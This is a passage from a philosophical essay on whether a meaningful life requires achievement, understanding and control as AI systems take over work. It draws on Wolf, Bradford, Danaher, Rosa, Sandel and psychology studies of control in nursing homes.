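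The philosopher Susan Wolf has a less demanding standard. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that meaning comes from loving something worthy of love and engaging with it in a positive way. Someone who spends her days on roller coasters and hot fudge sundaes may enjoy herself and still feel that something is missing, because there is nothing she loves. Someone who loves crosswords and does them all day also falls short, because Wolf thinks crosswords aren't worth devoting a life to. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods, who had condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill forever, took pity on him and made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would make Sisyphus's existence a good one, but Wolf disagrees because the stone still rolls back down.

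Wolf's account involves agency because it requires "engaging" with what is valuable. She holds that a person has to create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise actively affirm a valuable thing, not just recognise its value and feel warmly about it. But this requires much less than P2 does. Wolf's examples include visiting her brother in hospital and staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume. She has no control over her brother's illness, and she could sew the costume without knowing how a sewing machine works.

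She doesn't even have to succeed. The philosopher Robert Adams thinks that a magnificent failure can make a life highly meaningful. His example, which Stephen Macedo reports in his introduction to Wolf's book, is the leader of the failed plot to kill Hitler near the end of the Second World War. A defender of the magazine's view could answer that the plotter achieved something else, by showing the world that some Germans resisted. But his life would hardly have lost its meaning if the regime had kept the plot secret.

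### Feeling effective and being effective

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a thought experiment about a person who always feels effective but never does anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the version from his 1989 book *The Examined Life*. The machine can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace. People who plug in do so for life and forget having done it. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines and offer them to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. If only the feeling of being effective mattered, people would have every reason to plug in.

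Most people say they wouldn't plug into Nozick's experience machine. Weijers tested Nozick's earlier version, which offered two years at a time, and found that 84 per cent of participants preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven used a shorter text and found that 71 per cent did. Many philosophers concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, and that the best explanation is that something besides those feelings really is valuable.

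Later experiments weakened this argument. About a third of the people who refused in Weijers's test had ignored the rules of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others may have preferred the life they already had. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He asked 72 American students to imagine that their present lives were the simulation and that they could leave it. Nearly half chose to stay when he gave no details of the life outside, as did half of those told they would wake up as multimillionaires in Monaco.

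The even split between leaving and staying suggests that people care about both reality and keeping the life they have, although the groups were small. If only one mattered, nearly all of these students should have made the same choice. Weijers also tried to remove the influence of familiarity by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent much of his life in a machine. The share preferring reality fell by 40 percentage points. But some of what looks like habit may be loyalty, because leaving a familiar life also means leaving the people in it.

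De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning and fulfilment there. This is good evidence that meaning doesn't require a physical setting. It is weaker evidence that feeling effective is as good as being effective, because people in Second Life meet other people and make their own choices. They can actually design a house there, whereas Nozick's experience machine would give them only the experience of designing one.

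The thought experiment is also an imprecise test of P2, since a person who doesn't care about her own achievements may still refuse the machine because she would miss her sister. We need an account of what an achievement is to see what it adds to a life and how much understanding it requires.

### Three mathematicians

The philosopher Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) gives the most detailed account, which Bradford (2016) summarises for general readers in *Featured Philosop-her*. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. Reaching the top of Everest on foot is an achievement, but reaching it by helicopter isn't, because the helicopter makes it easy. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying a pair of shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The product, such as crossing the finish line of a marathon, need not be valuable in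 itself. The process must also be competent, so if someone works very hard towards a goal with a confused idea of what she is doing, the result is not her achievement even if it comes about.

Bradford explains the value of achievement with the Aristotelian idea that a good human life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. Difficult work exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason.

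The competence that achievement requires depends on understanding. Von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford* that a person causes something competently if she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring it about. A belief counts for more if it covers more of the chain of causes between her action and the result. How much she needs to know depends on the activity, so building a robot competently takes more knowledge than tying shoes. On this account, understanding is part of achievement, so if achievement is part of a meaningful life, at least some understanding is too.

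Suppose a mathematician, Ines, spends three years proving a conjecture about prime numbers. She knows why each step is there and what would go wrong without it. She can't explain how the main idea came to her on a bus, but competence can't require that, because nobody knows how their brain produces ideas. Once she had the idea, she could see what it was good for, and she turned it into a proof. The proof is an achievement on any account.

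Ruth spends four months checking a machine's 90-page proof line by line, and she finds and repairs a gap on page 61. The theorem isn't her achievement, because the machine had found nearly all of the argument before she saw it. But her work has given other mathematicians good reason to trust the proof. That was difficult, and she knows exactly how she did it. If she had instead run an automatic proof checker and reported the result, she might still have known how the result came about, but she wouldn't have done anything difficult.

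Clara types a conjecture into a machine one evening and in the morning finds a proof she can't follow. Her request caused the proof, and she has a true belief about how, since she knows that this machine often proves what people ask it to prove. But that belief covers only the first step, and everything that makes the text a proof happened after it. She has achieved very little, because her evening's work falls far below the threshold for competence as an attempt to prove a theorem, and although it may be a competent enough attempt to get one proved, that was easy.

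Extra effort wouldn't necessarily give her a stronger claim to the achievement. Suppose she tries thousands of requests over three years until one works, and she has no idea why. She has been very patient, but she understands no better than before how she got the proof. She has a better claim if she thought of the conjecture herself, because seeing that a question is worth asking can take years of work and a deep knowledge of the field, and the machine didn't do that for her.

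Clara also gains something, even if she achieves nothing. She can rationally believe the theorem based on Ruth's report, just as Hardwig's Ben can rely on Anna. If she then studies the proof for a year, she may come to understand it as well as Ines understands hers. In a lecture series at the University of Oxford (2024), the philosopher Thomas Hurka treated knowledge and achievement as separate goods. A person gains knowledge by making her mind match the world, and achieves something by making the world match her aim. Clara would have the knowledge without having proved the theorem. Most of the theorems mathematicians know were proved by someone else, and few mathematicians feel cheated by this.

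The example also separates understanding the proof from understanding the machine, a difference that P1 and P2 tend to obscure. Clara doesn't understand the proof, and Bradford's account doesn't require her to understand the machine. If researchers worked out how every part of the machine produces its answers and taught it all to Clara, she would have a mechanistic understanding of the machine, but she still wouldn't have proved the theorem. Ruth can check the proof without any of this knowledge. To achieve something, a person has to understand her own contribution to it, and better research into the insides of AI models can't give her a contribution.

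Von Kriegstein objects that, on Bradford's account, whether something counts as an achievement depends on how one classifies the activity. In Clara's case, the same evening's work looks incompetent under one description and competent under another. He also argues that knowledge and competence don't always go together. Epoché Magazine reports his example of a man who knows everything about how to drive but has never been in a car, and so can't drive competently. The opposite case is just as common, since many good cooks can't explain what they do. Bradford herself is open to replacing justified true beliefs with practical know-how or some other kind of grasp. That change would count the cooks as competent, but it wouldn't help Clara, who has no know-how in proving theorems either.

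### The achievement gap

What happens to Clara in an evening could happen to many people at work. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) begins with Lee Sedol, a South Korean who won 18 world titles at the board game Go. In 2016 he lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He retired three years later, saying he would not be at the top even if he became number one.

Danaher and Nyholm assess achievements by four variables: the value of what a person produces, how far the result comes from her own actions rather than luck, how much effort and time she puts in, and how voluntary her commitment is. They argue that automation tends to lower the first three. Someone whose job disappears loses whatever she could achieve in it. Someone who keeps her job may find that the machines do the valuable part and she keeps them running, like the road crew that sets up a musician's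 equipment. Or she may carry out a machine's plans, like an Amazon warehouse worker who follows the route an algorithm gives him. He may run around all day, but his effort goes into something less valuable than the planning he might once have done.

People who direct machines lose the least. An engineer who designs a car and has robots build it can still take credit for the car. But Danaher and Nyholm point out that AlphaGo's makers can't take credit for its moves, because it found its own strategies, which surprised them. This is the same gap as Clara's. The makers can, however, take credit for building a program that beat one of the best players in the world, which is a much larger achievement than a good move in Go.

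More generally, an achievement gap in one kind of work doesn't show that people will achieve less overall, since a machine that takes over one difficult task may make another possible. A biologist who no longer has to count cells may have time for experiments she could never have attempted. The reply *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* shares the general worry about automation but argues that the claim about gaps rests on several conceptual ambiguities. Danaher and Nyholm's argument is strongest for people who don't get such opportunities, and they stress that creative and supervisory jobs go mostly to a small elite.

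Danaher and Nyholm consider several remedies. Furniture workers could carve their own designs into machine-made tables, and at least one company already sells furniture finished by hand this way. People could learn to take pride in what a team achieves, or look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects. Danaher and Nyholm see a difficulty with each remedy. Pride in the team may feel empty to someone whose part in it is trivial, and machines may take over the hobbies too.

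Danaher takes the worry further in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019). Moral philosophers distinguish agents, who can act and answer for what they do, from patients, whom others can help or harm. Every person is both. Danaher argues that as robots do more for people, people's habits of agency will weaken and they will increasingly become patients. They would then be much like passengers, except that they might fully understand what the machines are doing for them.

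One answer is that people can still act by directing and choosing. A film director doesn't operate the camera or appear on the screen, but the film is her achievement. She asks for another take because she has something in mind and knows how a remark to an actor will change the scene. Choosing can take skill too, as when a photographer picks the one picture worth keeping from 2,000. But giving an instruction isn't always directing. A man who asks a machine for a moving film about his grandmother and accepts the first result has done about as much as Clara. He has begun to direct if he rejects 40 versions because none of them gets her laugh right.

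People have always received most of what they use from others, and nobody's life lacks meaning because she didn't purify her own drinking water. Danaher's conclusion follows only if machines will also take over so much that people no longer have enough to do that matters to them.

### If machines do everything better

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), one of the people building AI, writes that an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his claim there that, if progress continues at its present rate, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. He thinks people could still find purpose, because purpose has never depended on being the best in the world at something. But in his view, society would have to stop tying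 people's worth to the economic value they produce.

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds that people who lose their jobs will need money and also meaning, purpose and agency, which are ultimately more important. He is optimistic that people can find these, because some still devote their lives to chess, Go and climbing mountains, and others still revere them for it, even though machines can do all of these better. He thinks policy can only give people more time to find purpose, by slowing job losses and supporting those who lose their jobs, and can't supply it directly.

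Lee Sedol's retirement is a difficult case for this optimism, since he gave up one of the games that Amodei mentions. But Bradford's account supports Amodei. A game of Go was as difficult for Lee after AlphaGo as before, so winning it was just as much of an achievement. He lost the chance to be the best, but nearly everyone who plays Go does so without that chance.

The larger problem is that most work, unlike climbing mountains or playing board games, is done mainly for its result. The summit is worth little to a climber without the climb, but a medical researcher wants a cure. If a machine offered her one and she turned it down to spend ten years finding her own, her patients would be right to be furious. If machines did everything better, people would still have plenty of difficult things to do, but few that anyone needed them to do.

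In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people want, so nobody needs to work. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, accepts the rule against carrying the ball to the hole because such rules make the game possible. In Suits's utopia, a man who misses work can still build houses by hand, but he is playing a game, since he could have a house just by asking. Suits concluded that game-playing would be the ideal of existence, though his hero, the Grasshopper, foresees that many people would find such a life not worth living once they realised that they were only playing.

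In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher defends a version of Suits's idea. He compares a future in which people merge with machines to keep up with them and one in which people leave the serious work to machines and live for games and other low-stakes pursuits. He prefers the second, which he calls a virtual utopia, although much of it need not happen on a computer. It differs from Nozick's machine because the players really acquire skills, make friends and win or lose.

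Whether such a life could be meaningful depends on whether games are worth loving. Wolf would count endless crosswords as worthless, and a life of games may look like a more sociable version of them. Bradford replies in effect that people already value difficulty for its own sake. They bake bread and brew beer at home when they could buy better, and what people do in their free time is a good guide to what they find worth doing for itself. In his comments on Wolf's book, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that anyone needs a philosopher's standard of worth. He argues that people find lasting fulfilment in breeding horses, around which they build friendships and whole lives, but not in staring at goldfish. Chess resembles horse breeding in this respect, since it has clubs, teachers and centuries of study. A life of chess therefore seems more promising than Wolf's crosswords suggest, though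 it would still be a loss for someone who had wanted to cure a disease.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that the problem may go deeper than work. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people lose their jobs but still have useful things to do in their free time, from deep redundancy, in which those activities become pointless too. Someone who runs to stay fit would have no need to run if a pill worked better. Shopping would be pointless if a machine knew people's tastes better than they did, and even parents might find that a robot looked after their children better than they could. Bostrom thinks people in such a world could still have great pleasure and rich experience, and could set themselves artificial goals, as people do in games. Some purposes would also survive because of what other people want. If a woman wants her brother to play the piano at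 her wedding, even a machine that plays better can't do it for him, because her wish is for him to play.

### Love, care and appreciation

The example of the brother at the piano suggests an objection to basing meaning on achievement. When asked what makes their lives worthwhile, people often mention their children before their accomplishments. Bradford would say that raising a family and keeping up a good relationship are achievements too, because they are difficult. That seems true, but it is an odd explanation of why they matter. A mother whose baby sleeps through the night doesn't have a less meaningful life than one whose baby screams. Bradford partly accepts this, since she says such lives are rich in other values and that achievement is only one of the things that make them go well.

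A man who visits his elderly father every Sunday doesn't produce anything there, and his father won't get better. The visit is valuable because of who the two men are to each other. A robot might tell better stories and never lose its patience, but it isn't the father's son. Love of this kind therefore doesn't become redundant as machines improve, nor does it end when a project succeeds. Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, observes that people commonly think success in worthwhile projects gives life its meaning, and asks what they will do once they have succeeded.

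Love does need some agency. On Wolf's account, the son has to act on his love, such as by making the drive. If he only thought fondly of his father on Sundays, he would be recognising something valuable without engaging with it. But the drive counts even if a phone chose the route.

Appreciation is a harder case for Wolf. A woman who can no longer leave her bed may spend her afternoons listening closely to Schubert. She isn't creating or protecting anything. Wolf counts honouring a valuable thing as a way of engaging with it, and listening this closely may honour the music, though it comes near the passive recognition that Wolf says isn't enough. Still, it would be harsh to deny that those afternoons add meaning to the woman's life, and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine built her speakers.

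P2 is therefore false if leading one's own life means achieving things or controlling the systems one lives among, but plausible if it means only doing something, however small, for the sake of something one cares about. Understanding matters in a further way to people who find meaning mainly in achievement, because they need to know what they themselves contributed. A 55-year-old surgeon who has lived for her work can't find the same meaning in grandchildren or chess by the end of the year. Slower job losses would give her time to adjust, which a younger colleague may not need.

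## The case that a meaningful life needs limits to control

People can find meaning in things they hardly control, such as a visit to a sick brother. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa makes the stronger claim that trying to control everything drains life of meaning. *The uncontrollability of the world* (Rosa, 2020) starts from a child's memory of the first snow of the year. The snow transforms the street without anyone doing anything, like "an unexpected gift". People can't make it, command it or plan for it far ahead. Ski resorts make artificial snow that is good enough for skiing, but few children are excited to see it.

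Susen (2024), in *Humanity and Uncontrollability*, explains that for Rosa, making the world controllable means making it visible, reachable, manageable and useful. A snowy mountain becomes visible when surveyors map it and reachable when a road goes up it. Avalanche barriers make it manageable, and a ski lift makes it useful. Any one of these steps may be sensible, but Rosa objects to treating everything this way, including one's own sleep and daily step count. He thinks a world people had fully planned and mastered would be dead, because nothing in it would move them. He sees burnout and depression as expressions of a modern fear that this is happening. D'Ambrosio (2021), in *Control Everything*, a sympathetic review of Rosa's book, concedes that the evidence for this hypothesis is incomplete.

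Control can also defeat itself. A review in Front Porch Republic points out that a person who tries to force herself to sleep will stay awake. On a larger scale, Rosa argues that attempts at control have side effects that nobody can control. His examples include nuclear disasters (Vox, *Sociologist Hartmut Rosa on control*) and financial markets (*Tuning Back to the World*, Rosa, Cosenza and Gifuni, 2026). AI would fit this pattern, since people build it to manage more of the world and then can't fully predict it. Rosa also says people feel less safe the more locks, cameras and alarms they install, but that may be because frightened people buy more of them.

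### A world that can answer

Rosa calls the relation that too much control destroys "resonance", and says it has four features: something touches a person, she responds and feels that her response gets through, the encounter changes her, and nobody could have guaranteed that it would happen or predicted how it would turn out. Buying a concert ticket, for example, doesn't guarantee resonance. Rosa says he has twice gone to a Pink Floyd concert full of excitement and felt no resonance at all.

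In an essay for Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, Rosa writes that resonance needs self-efficacy, the sense that one can reach out and answer, as well as the experience of being moved. This second mark keeps his argument from being a defence of helplessness. In his book, he distinguishes a world that people can reach from one they can control without limit, and says that resonance requires only the first. We can't reach a friend who never picks up the phone, but one who agreed with everything we said would soon be dull. In *Beethoven, the Sailor, the Boy and the Nazi* (2020), a reply to his critics, Rosa insists that resonance needs difference and not harmony.

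Rosa recommended to his interviewers a kind of trust as the alternative to control. A person admits that she can't control what tomorrow brings but trusts that she will be able to deal with it. Fear, competition and lack of time all make resonance less likely. Somebody rushing to catch a plane, for example, has to ignore even a stranger she might have fallen in love with. Rosa objects to speed when it alienates people from the world, but he doesn't think slowing down is good in itself.

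The theory is hard to test. According to Bacrău, another reviewer, Rosa holds that a thing loses its resonance once people control it completely, so there must always be an "obstinate remainder" that resists them. But a woman can own a recording, play it whenever she likes, know every note and still cry at the slow movement. Rosa can answer that something in the music is still beyond her control, but if he can say this whenever something moves someone, no example could count against his theory. His point is more convincing as a warning about trying to control an experience, because a listener who plays the slow movement in order to cry, and checks whether it is working, probably won't cry.

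### Gifts, providence and fate

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the American philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) applies a similar thought to parents. He opposes using genetic engineering to make healthy children taller or cleverer. Other critics worry that enhancement weakens human agency, for instance when a drug replaces training. Sandel thinks the deeper danger is "hyperagency", the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. Parents love their children without having chosen their traits, and he thinks this teaches them what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". Sandel still thinks parents should have a sick child treated and help a musical one to practise.

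He also expects mastery to make people responsible for too much. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place may one day blame him for being too short. He thinks the successful owe something to others partly because their talents were luck, so mastery would also give them less reason to share. The point about responsibility applies to AI as well. Suppose that an AI gave excellent advice on every decision, and a father let his son walk home without consulting it. If the boy slipped and broke his arm, the father might have to explain why he hadn't asked. He would be free not to use the AI, but he could no longer blame the accident on bad luck.

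Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, replies that Sandel runs together two meanings of "unbidden". A speaker's last-minute cancellation is unbidden for the organisers, but the speaker chose it. Something is absolutely unbidden only if it happens independently of anyone's agency. Kahane sees no reason to leave things to chance in this sense when people could make them better, since doing so suggests that they don't much care. He adds that those who would ban a technology to preserve the unbidden are trying to master the future themselves. This reply is fair against anyone who values chance for its own sake, but less effective against Sandel's worry about responsibility, because a society can have good reasons to decide that nobody should make some choices.

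Kahane's distinction also changes how one should understand religious trust. He argues that if God exists, nothing is absolutely unbidden, because some agent is ultimately responsible for everything. The Moravian Church, a Protestant movement, once drew lots to make important decisions, including whether a couple should marry. Its members believed the lots expressed God's good will, so they weren't leaving marriage to chance. A believer who says "Thy will be done" at a sickbed likewise trusts that the illness is part of some larger good.

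Such trust can give a person's life meaning even if she doesn't understand how things fit together. In the Book of Job, God answers Job's complaints by asking where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and never tells him why he suffered. A believer can accept this and still feel that her life matters to someone who does understand it. Psychologists would call that mattering without full coherence. But her trust depends on her belief that God is good. If she knew only that an immensely powerful being was running her life for reasons she couldn't grasp, she would have more reason to feel dread than comfort.

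The Stoics instead looked for freedom within the mind. *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* separates what is up to us (our opinions, desires, aversions and actions) from what isn't (our bodies, property, reputation and public office). Epictetus warns that people who treat the second group as their own will be frustrated and blame gods and men. He had been a slave, so he knew how little a person may control outside his own mind, but following his advice requires a great deal of control inside it. The advice also has a religious side. The Dickinson College Commentaries on the *Handbook* explain that "nature" for the Stoics meant a universe that a god orders and guides rationally.

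### Snow, a feed and a city

Leaving God aside, nobody sends the snow, so there is no one to persuade and no one who profits when people put up with it. Resenting it is therefore pointless, but people can still respond by building a snowman or clearing a neighbour's path. However, the snow that delights a child in a heated house may kill a man sleeping in a doorway, who needs more control over the cold. Uncontrollability can't be valuable in itself, because then an earthquake would be valuable too.

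A feed of recommended videos is also unpredictable, at least for the person watching. It plays a woman a song by a guitarist she had never heard of, and she likes it so much that she starts learning the guitar. Her relation to the song has all four marks of resonance, but her relation to the feed has hardly any of them. She can skip a video, but she has little idea what difference that makes, and the feed may change her tastes in ways she never agreed to. Rosa told his interviewers that the transformation he has in mind is one a person consents to.

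The company that owns the feed can make the viewer controllable in all four of Rosa's senses. It makes her visible by recording what she watches, and reachable by sending notifications to her phone when she is in bed. It manages her by adjusting what it shows her until she stays longer, and makes her useful by selling her attention to advertisers. The company largely controls what she experiences as uncontrollable. C. S. Lewis argued more generally in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what people call man's power over nature is often the power of some people over others.

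The company could reply that none of its staff chose that particular song, and that its engineers may not know why the model picked it. That is true, but a casino doesn't choose where the roulette ball lands either, and it still sets the odds and could change them. Many outcomes fall between Kahane's cancelled lecture and the absolutely unbidden, in that nobody chose them but somebody chose the process that produced them. The owner of such a process benefits if people accept its results as they accept the weather. Epictetus gives people a further reason not to, since a feed acts on opinions and desires, which he considered up to us. A Stoic who calmly accepts the loss of his property could therefore still have reason to delete the app.

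Rosa thinks resonance takes more than unpredictability, because what people encounter must also "speak" to them. Dice, for example, are unpredictable, but nobody feels addressed by them. Blue Labyrinths' *Resonance Theory* (2021) contrasts a living dog, whose reactions nobody can guarantee, with a robot dog, whose programmed responses lead its owner to expect more of the same. Language models have weakened this contrast because they surprise even their makers, but whether a chatbot can "speak" to people in more than a literal sense is an open question. Rosa ties agency to will and desire, but said in 2026 that he was still searching for a concept of it, and that one of his questions was how humans differ from robots.

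Suppose a company's AI runs a city. It sets the bus routes, maintains the water supply and assigns school places, and for ten years it has done this better than the council ever did, though nobody understands how. In one version, the residents can't change anything. In the other, a woman who wants to keep the bus stop outside her mother's flat can ask for it, and she either gets it or hears why she can't. Independent inspectors also check the system in this version, and the residents can vote to replace it.

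Lives in the first city may be full of meaning. People have children, friends and choirs, and more time for all of them because the buses run reliably. But they owe this to the AI's good results, not to their lack of control over it. Rosa would also find something missing there, because he sees the promise of democracy as citizens shaping their common world together. The second city is reachable in his sense, although no single resident controls it, while residents of the first are at best subject to a benevolent ruler.

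Ten good years give the residents of the first city some reason to trust the AI, as any expert's record would. But their trust differs from a believer's trust in God, because the believer takes God's goodness to be permanent, while a company can quickly change its aims or its owner. The residents' trust is reasonable only as long as somebody keeps checking that the AI still deserves it, which is easier in the second city. Even then, trust only makes it sensible to do without control and doesn't make the lack of control an advantage.

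One can test where limits to control matter by imagining that people could have complete control with no other drawbacks. A wife who could adjust her husband's affections as she pleased would lose what she most valued, since his love is worth having partly because he gives it freely. A chess player who could dictate her opponent's moves would have no game, and a child who could order snow would lose the surprise. In these cases, a limit to control is part of the good itself. The limit can still depend on people's choices, since the husband could have loved someone else and the players chose their rules.

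The city fails this test because its residents would lose nothing they cared about if they could inspect and overrule the AI without any effort. The viewer would lose little if she could set the aims of her feed, because she could still ask it to surprise her. In practice, control always takes some effort, and a resident who spent every evening supervising bus routes would have less time for the choir. That is a reason to leave the supervision to people she can rely on, but not a reason to leave the system unsupervised.

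Complete mastery would destroy love, surprise and play, which is another reason not to read P2 as requiring it. But P2 can still require more than acting for the sake of something one cares about. A person's response should also be able to make a difference, and she shouldn't change in ways she would reject if she knew about them. By this standard, the feed may be a greater threat than the AI that runs the buses, even if she understands the feed better, because the feed can change what she cares about.

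## What psychology has found about control, coherence and meaning

People in a city that an unaccountable AI runs well may have good reason to object and still feel that their lives are full of meaning. Whether a lack of control or understanding weakens that feeling is a causal question, so evidence can help answer it. Psychologists have given some people more control than others, or shown some people orderly things and others disorderly ones, and then compared how they felt. Most of the best-known experiments are small, and several have not held up well.

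### What people judge when they judge their lives

Psychologists usually measure the sense of meaning by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "My life is meaningful". Frank Martela and Michael Steger argued in 2016 that researchers should separately study the three parts of this feeling: coherence, purpose and mattering. *Validation of the German version of the meaning in life measure* explains that, on their account, a person gains coherence by connecting the events of her life into larger themes. A nurse has coherence if she can say how her mother's illness led her into nursing. She has purpose if she is working towards opening a hospice, and a sense of mattering if she believes that her patients are better off because of her.

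Martela and colleagues (2023) gave 241 people short descriptions of lives, each emphasising one of the three parts, and the readers could tell them apart. But *Better Later Than Never*, an article on meaning in old age, points out that mattering isn't a well-defined term, and suggests that people may struggle to believe their lives matter unless they matter to somebody else.

In *Meaning Is About Mattering*, Costin and Vignoles (2020) define coherence as the feeling of making sense of one's experiences in life. It is the part of meaning closest to understanding, so if living among opaque machines makes life feel less meaningful, one would expect coherence to suffer first. But the term refers to a person's own life, so the nurse can have plenty of coherence without knowing how the pump beside the bed measures out a drug. She might lose some if an algorithm moved her to another ward and nobody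 could tell her why, because she would be unable to make sense of something that had happened to her.

Earlier research had shown that people who score high on coherence, purpose and mattering also tend to call their lives meaningful, and that the three together accounted for 60 to 71 per cent of the variation in how meaningful people said their lives were. We can't tell from this correlation which feeling comes first, and part of it may be circular. One widely used questionnaire measures meaning with statements such as "I understand my life's meaning", so a sense of understanding predicts high scores partly because the questionnaire already measures it.

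Costin and Vignoles therefore wrote new statements that kept the four feelings apart, and in two studies they questioned the same people twice, a month apart. The first study had 168 students, of whom 126 returned. The second, whose predictions they registered in advance, had 442 participants recruited online, of whom 326 returned. In both, mattering was the only one of the three that predicted how meaningful people judged their lives a month later, after adjusting for the other two and for people's initial judgments of meaning. The coefficients were 0.22 and 0.21, so a person who scored a standard deviation higher on mattering than someone otherwise similar on these measures (roughly, a typical gap between two people) scored, on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on meaning a month later. For coherence, the coefficients were 0.08 and −0.03, too close to zero to distinguish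 from chance.

Costin and Vignoles also found some sign that meaning influences coherence. When they looked at the two by themselves, people who found their lives meaningful in the first month reported more coherence in the second, but coherence did not predict later meaning. Perhaps people who already feel that life is worthwhile find it easier to see a pattern in it.

The study is limited because people's answers changed little in a month, and because something unmeasured, such as a new friendship, could have raised their sense of mattering first and their sense of meaning later. Still, it counts against the idea that understanding is the main thing that makes life feel meaningful. If mattering counts for more, AI would threaten the feeling of meaning more by leaving people with nobody who needs them than by being hard to understand. A nurse whose patients preferred a robot would have this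 problem even if she understood the robot perfectly.

### Houseplants and visitors

In the 1970s, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran a famous experiment on control in a Connecticut nursing home. They suspected that residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide. One group of residents heard a talk about their responsibility for themselves and got some choices and a plant to look after. The other group heard about the staff's responsibility for them, and the staff watered their plants. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Langer and Rodin reported that the first group became more alert, more active and generally happier than the second.

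The changes were modest. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the first group's average happiness score rose from 6.31 a week before the talk to 6.65 three weeks after it, while the second group's fell from 5.99 to 5.84. These figures cover only 45 people, because about half of those approached gave no usable answers.

When Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. They reported this in 1977 as a highly significant difference, and the study became a classic, but they had made a statistical error. The correction, quoted in Hall's *Hotels and houseplants*, lowered the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.73 and called for "a more cautious interpretation". In a post to a mailing list of psychology teachers, the psychologist Christopher Green (2014) gave the corrected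 probability as about 0.08, which means that if the treatment had done nothing, chance alone would produce a gap this large about eight times in a hundred.

Cutting the death rate from 30 per cent to 15 would be a huge benefit, but a study of 91 people is too small to distinguish that difference from luck. Hall therefore can't conclude, as he does, that there was no real effect on mortality. His more damaging objection is that Langer and Rodin assigned the treatments by floor, so that neighbours wouldn't discuss them. Residents of the fourth floor got the talk about responsibility, and those on the second floor got the other one. If the fourth floor had more sunlight or kinder staff, its residents might have done better anyway, and no recalculation can correct for that.

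The correction has had little influence. Hall estimates that the original mortality paper has more than 900 citations and the correction perhaps three. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* still treats the first nursing-home study as showing that more discretion and responsibility improve residents' health. It also mentions newer evidence that residents suffer fewer adverse health events after a nursing home becomes more homelike, but such reforms change the building and the daily routine as well as how much control residents have.

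Even if the benefit was real, its cause is unclear. A resident who kept a plant alive had something that depended on her as well as something to control, so the improvement could have come from being needed rather than from having control.

The psychologist Richard Schulz separated these possibilities better in an experiment he published in 1976. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups, three of which received visits from students. Residents in the first group decided when the student would come and how long the visit would last. Those in the second had no say but knew the times in advance. The third group received as many visits without warning, and the fourth received none. Residents who chose the times and those who only knew them did about equally well, and both groups did better than residents who got surprise visits or no visits.

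For these residents, then, knowing what to expect seems to have provided most of the benefit of control. A streetcar passenger who relies on the timetable has the same kind of knowledge. However, with about ten people in each group, Schulz could easily have missed a moderate added benefit from actual control.

In 1978, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported that they had followed up with the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment and found no lasting benefit. The residents who had controlled or predicted their visits declined sharply in health and zest for life once the experiment ended, while the other two groups remained stable. The residents who got surprise visits had also lost their visitors, so the decline can't have come simply from missing the company. It seems more likely to have come from losing some order in their week, though the groups were so small that a few illnesses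 could have produced much of the difference.

Schulz and Hanusa thought that Langer and Rodin's residents might have kept their gains because the talk had encouraged them to see themselves as capable people, and they could go on believing this after the researchers left. Residents who controlled a student's visits lost that control when the visits stopped. If this explanation is right, a person who has learned to rely on a tool and then loses it may be worse off than someone who never had it. That is relevant to P3, the claim that people are losing understanding and influence they used to have, but less relevant to children who have known only opaque machines.

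These experiments measured happiness, activity and health rather than a sense of meaning. *Caregiver interactions, perceived control, and meaning in life of elderly* measured meaning directly in a survey of older people living in institutions. Residents who felt more in control found their lives more meaningful, with a coefficient of 0.26 after the researchers adjusted for age, income and other differences. The coefficient for residents' interactions with caregivers was higher, at 0.37. These are correlations, and cheerful residents may have given favourable answers to every question.

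### Willingness and competence

According to Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, one of the most influential theories of motivation, people need three things to flourish: autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties to others). Deci and Ryan use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly, for reasons one endorses. The opposite is feeling pressured, whether by a boss or by one's own guilt. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require control, so the theory doesn't predict that passengers will be unhappy just because they lack it.

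Autonomy in this sense is compatible with heavy dependence. A patient who follows her surgeon's advice because she trusts him is acting autonomously, although she controls nothing during the operation. A shop manager may control her staff, stock and opening hours, but she has little autonomy if she stays in the job only because her father would be ashamed if she left.

Competence is the feeling that one can achieve what one is trying to do. This comes closer to control, but a person doesn't need to feel competent at everything. A cook who is good with her oven can satisfy her need for competence in the kitchen and leave the power grid to others. The theory predicts trouble if machines take over so many tasks that she no longer gets better at anything, a possibility that worries Danaher and Nyholm.

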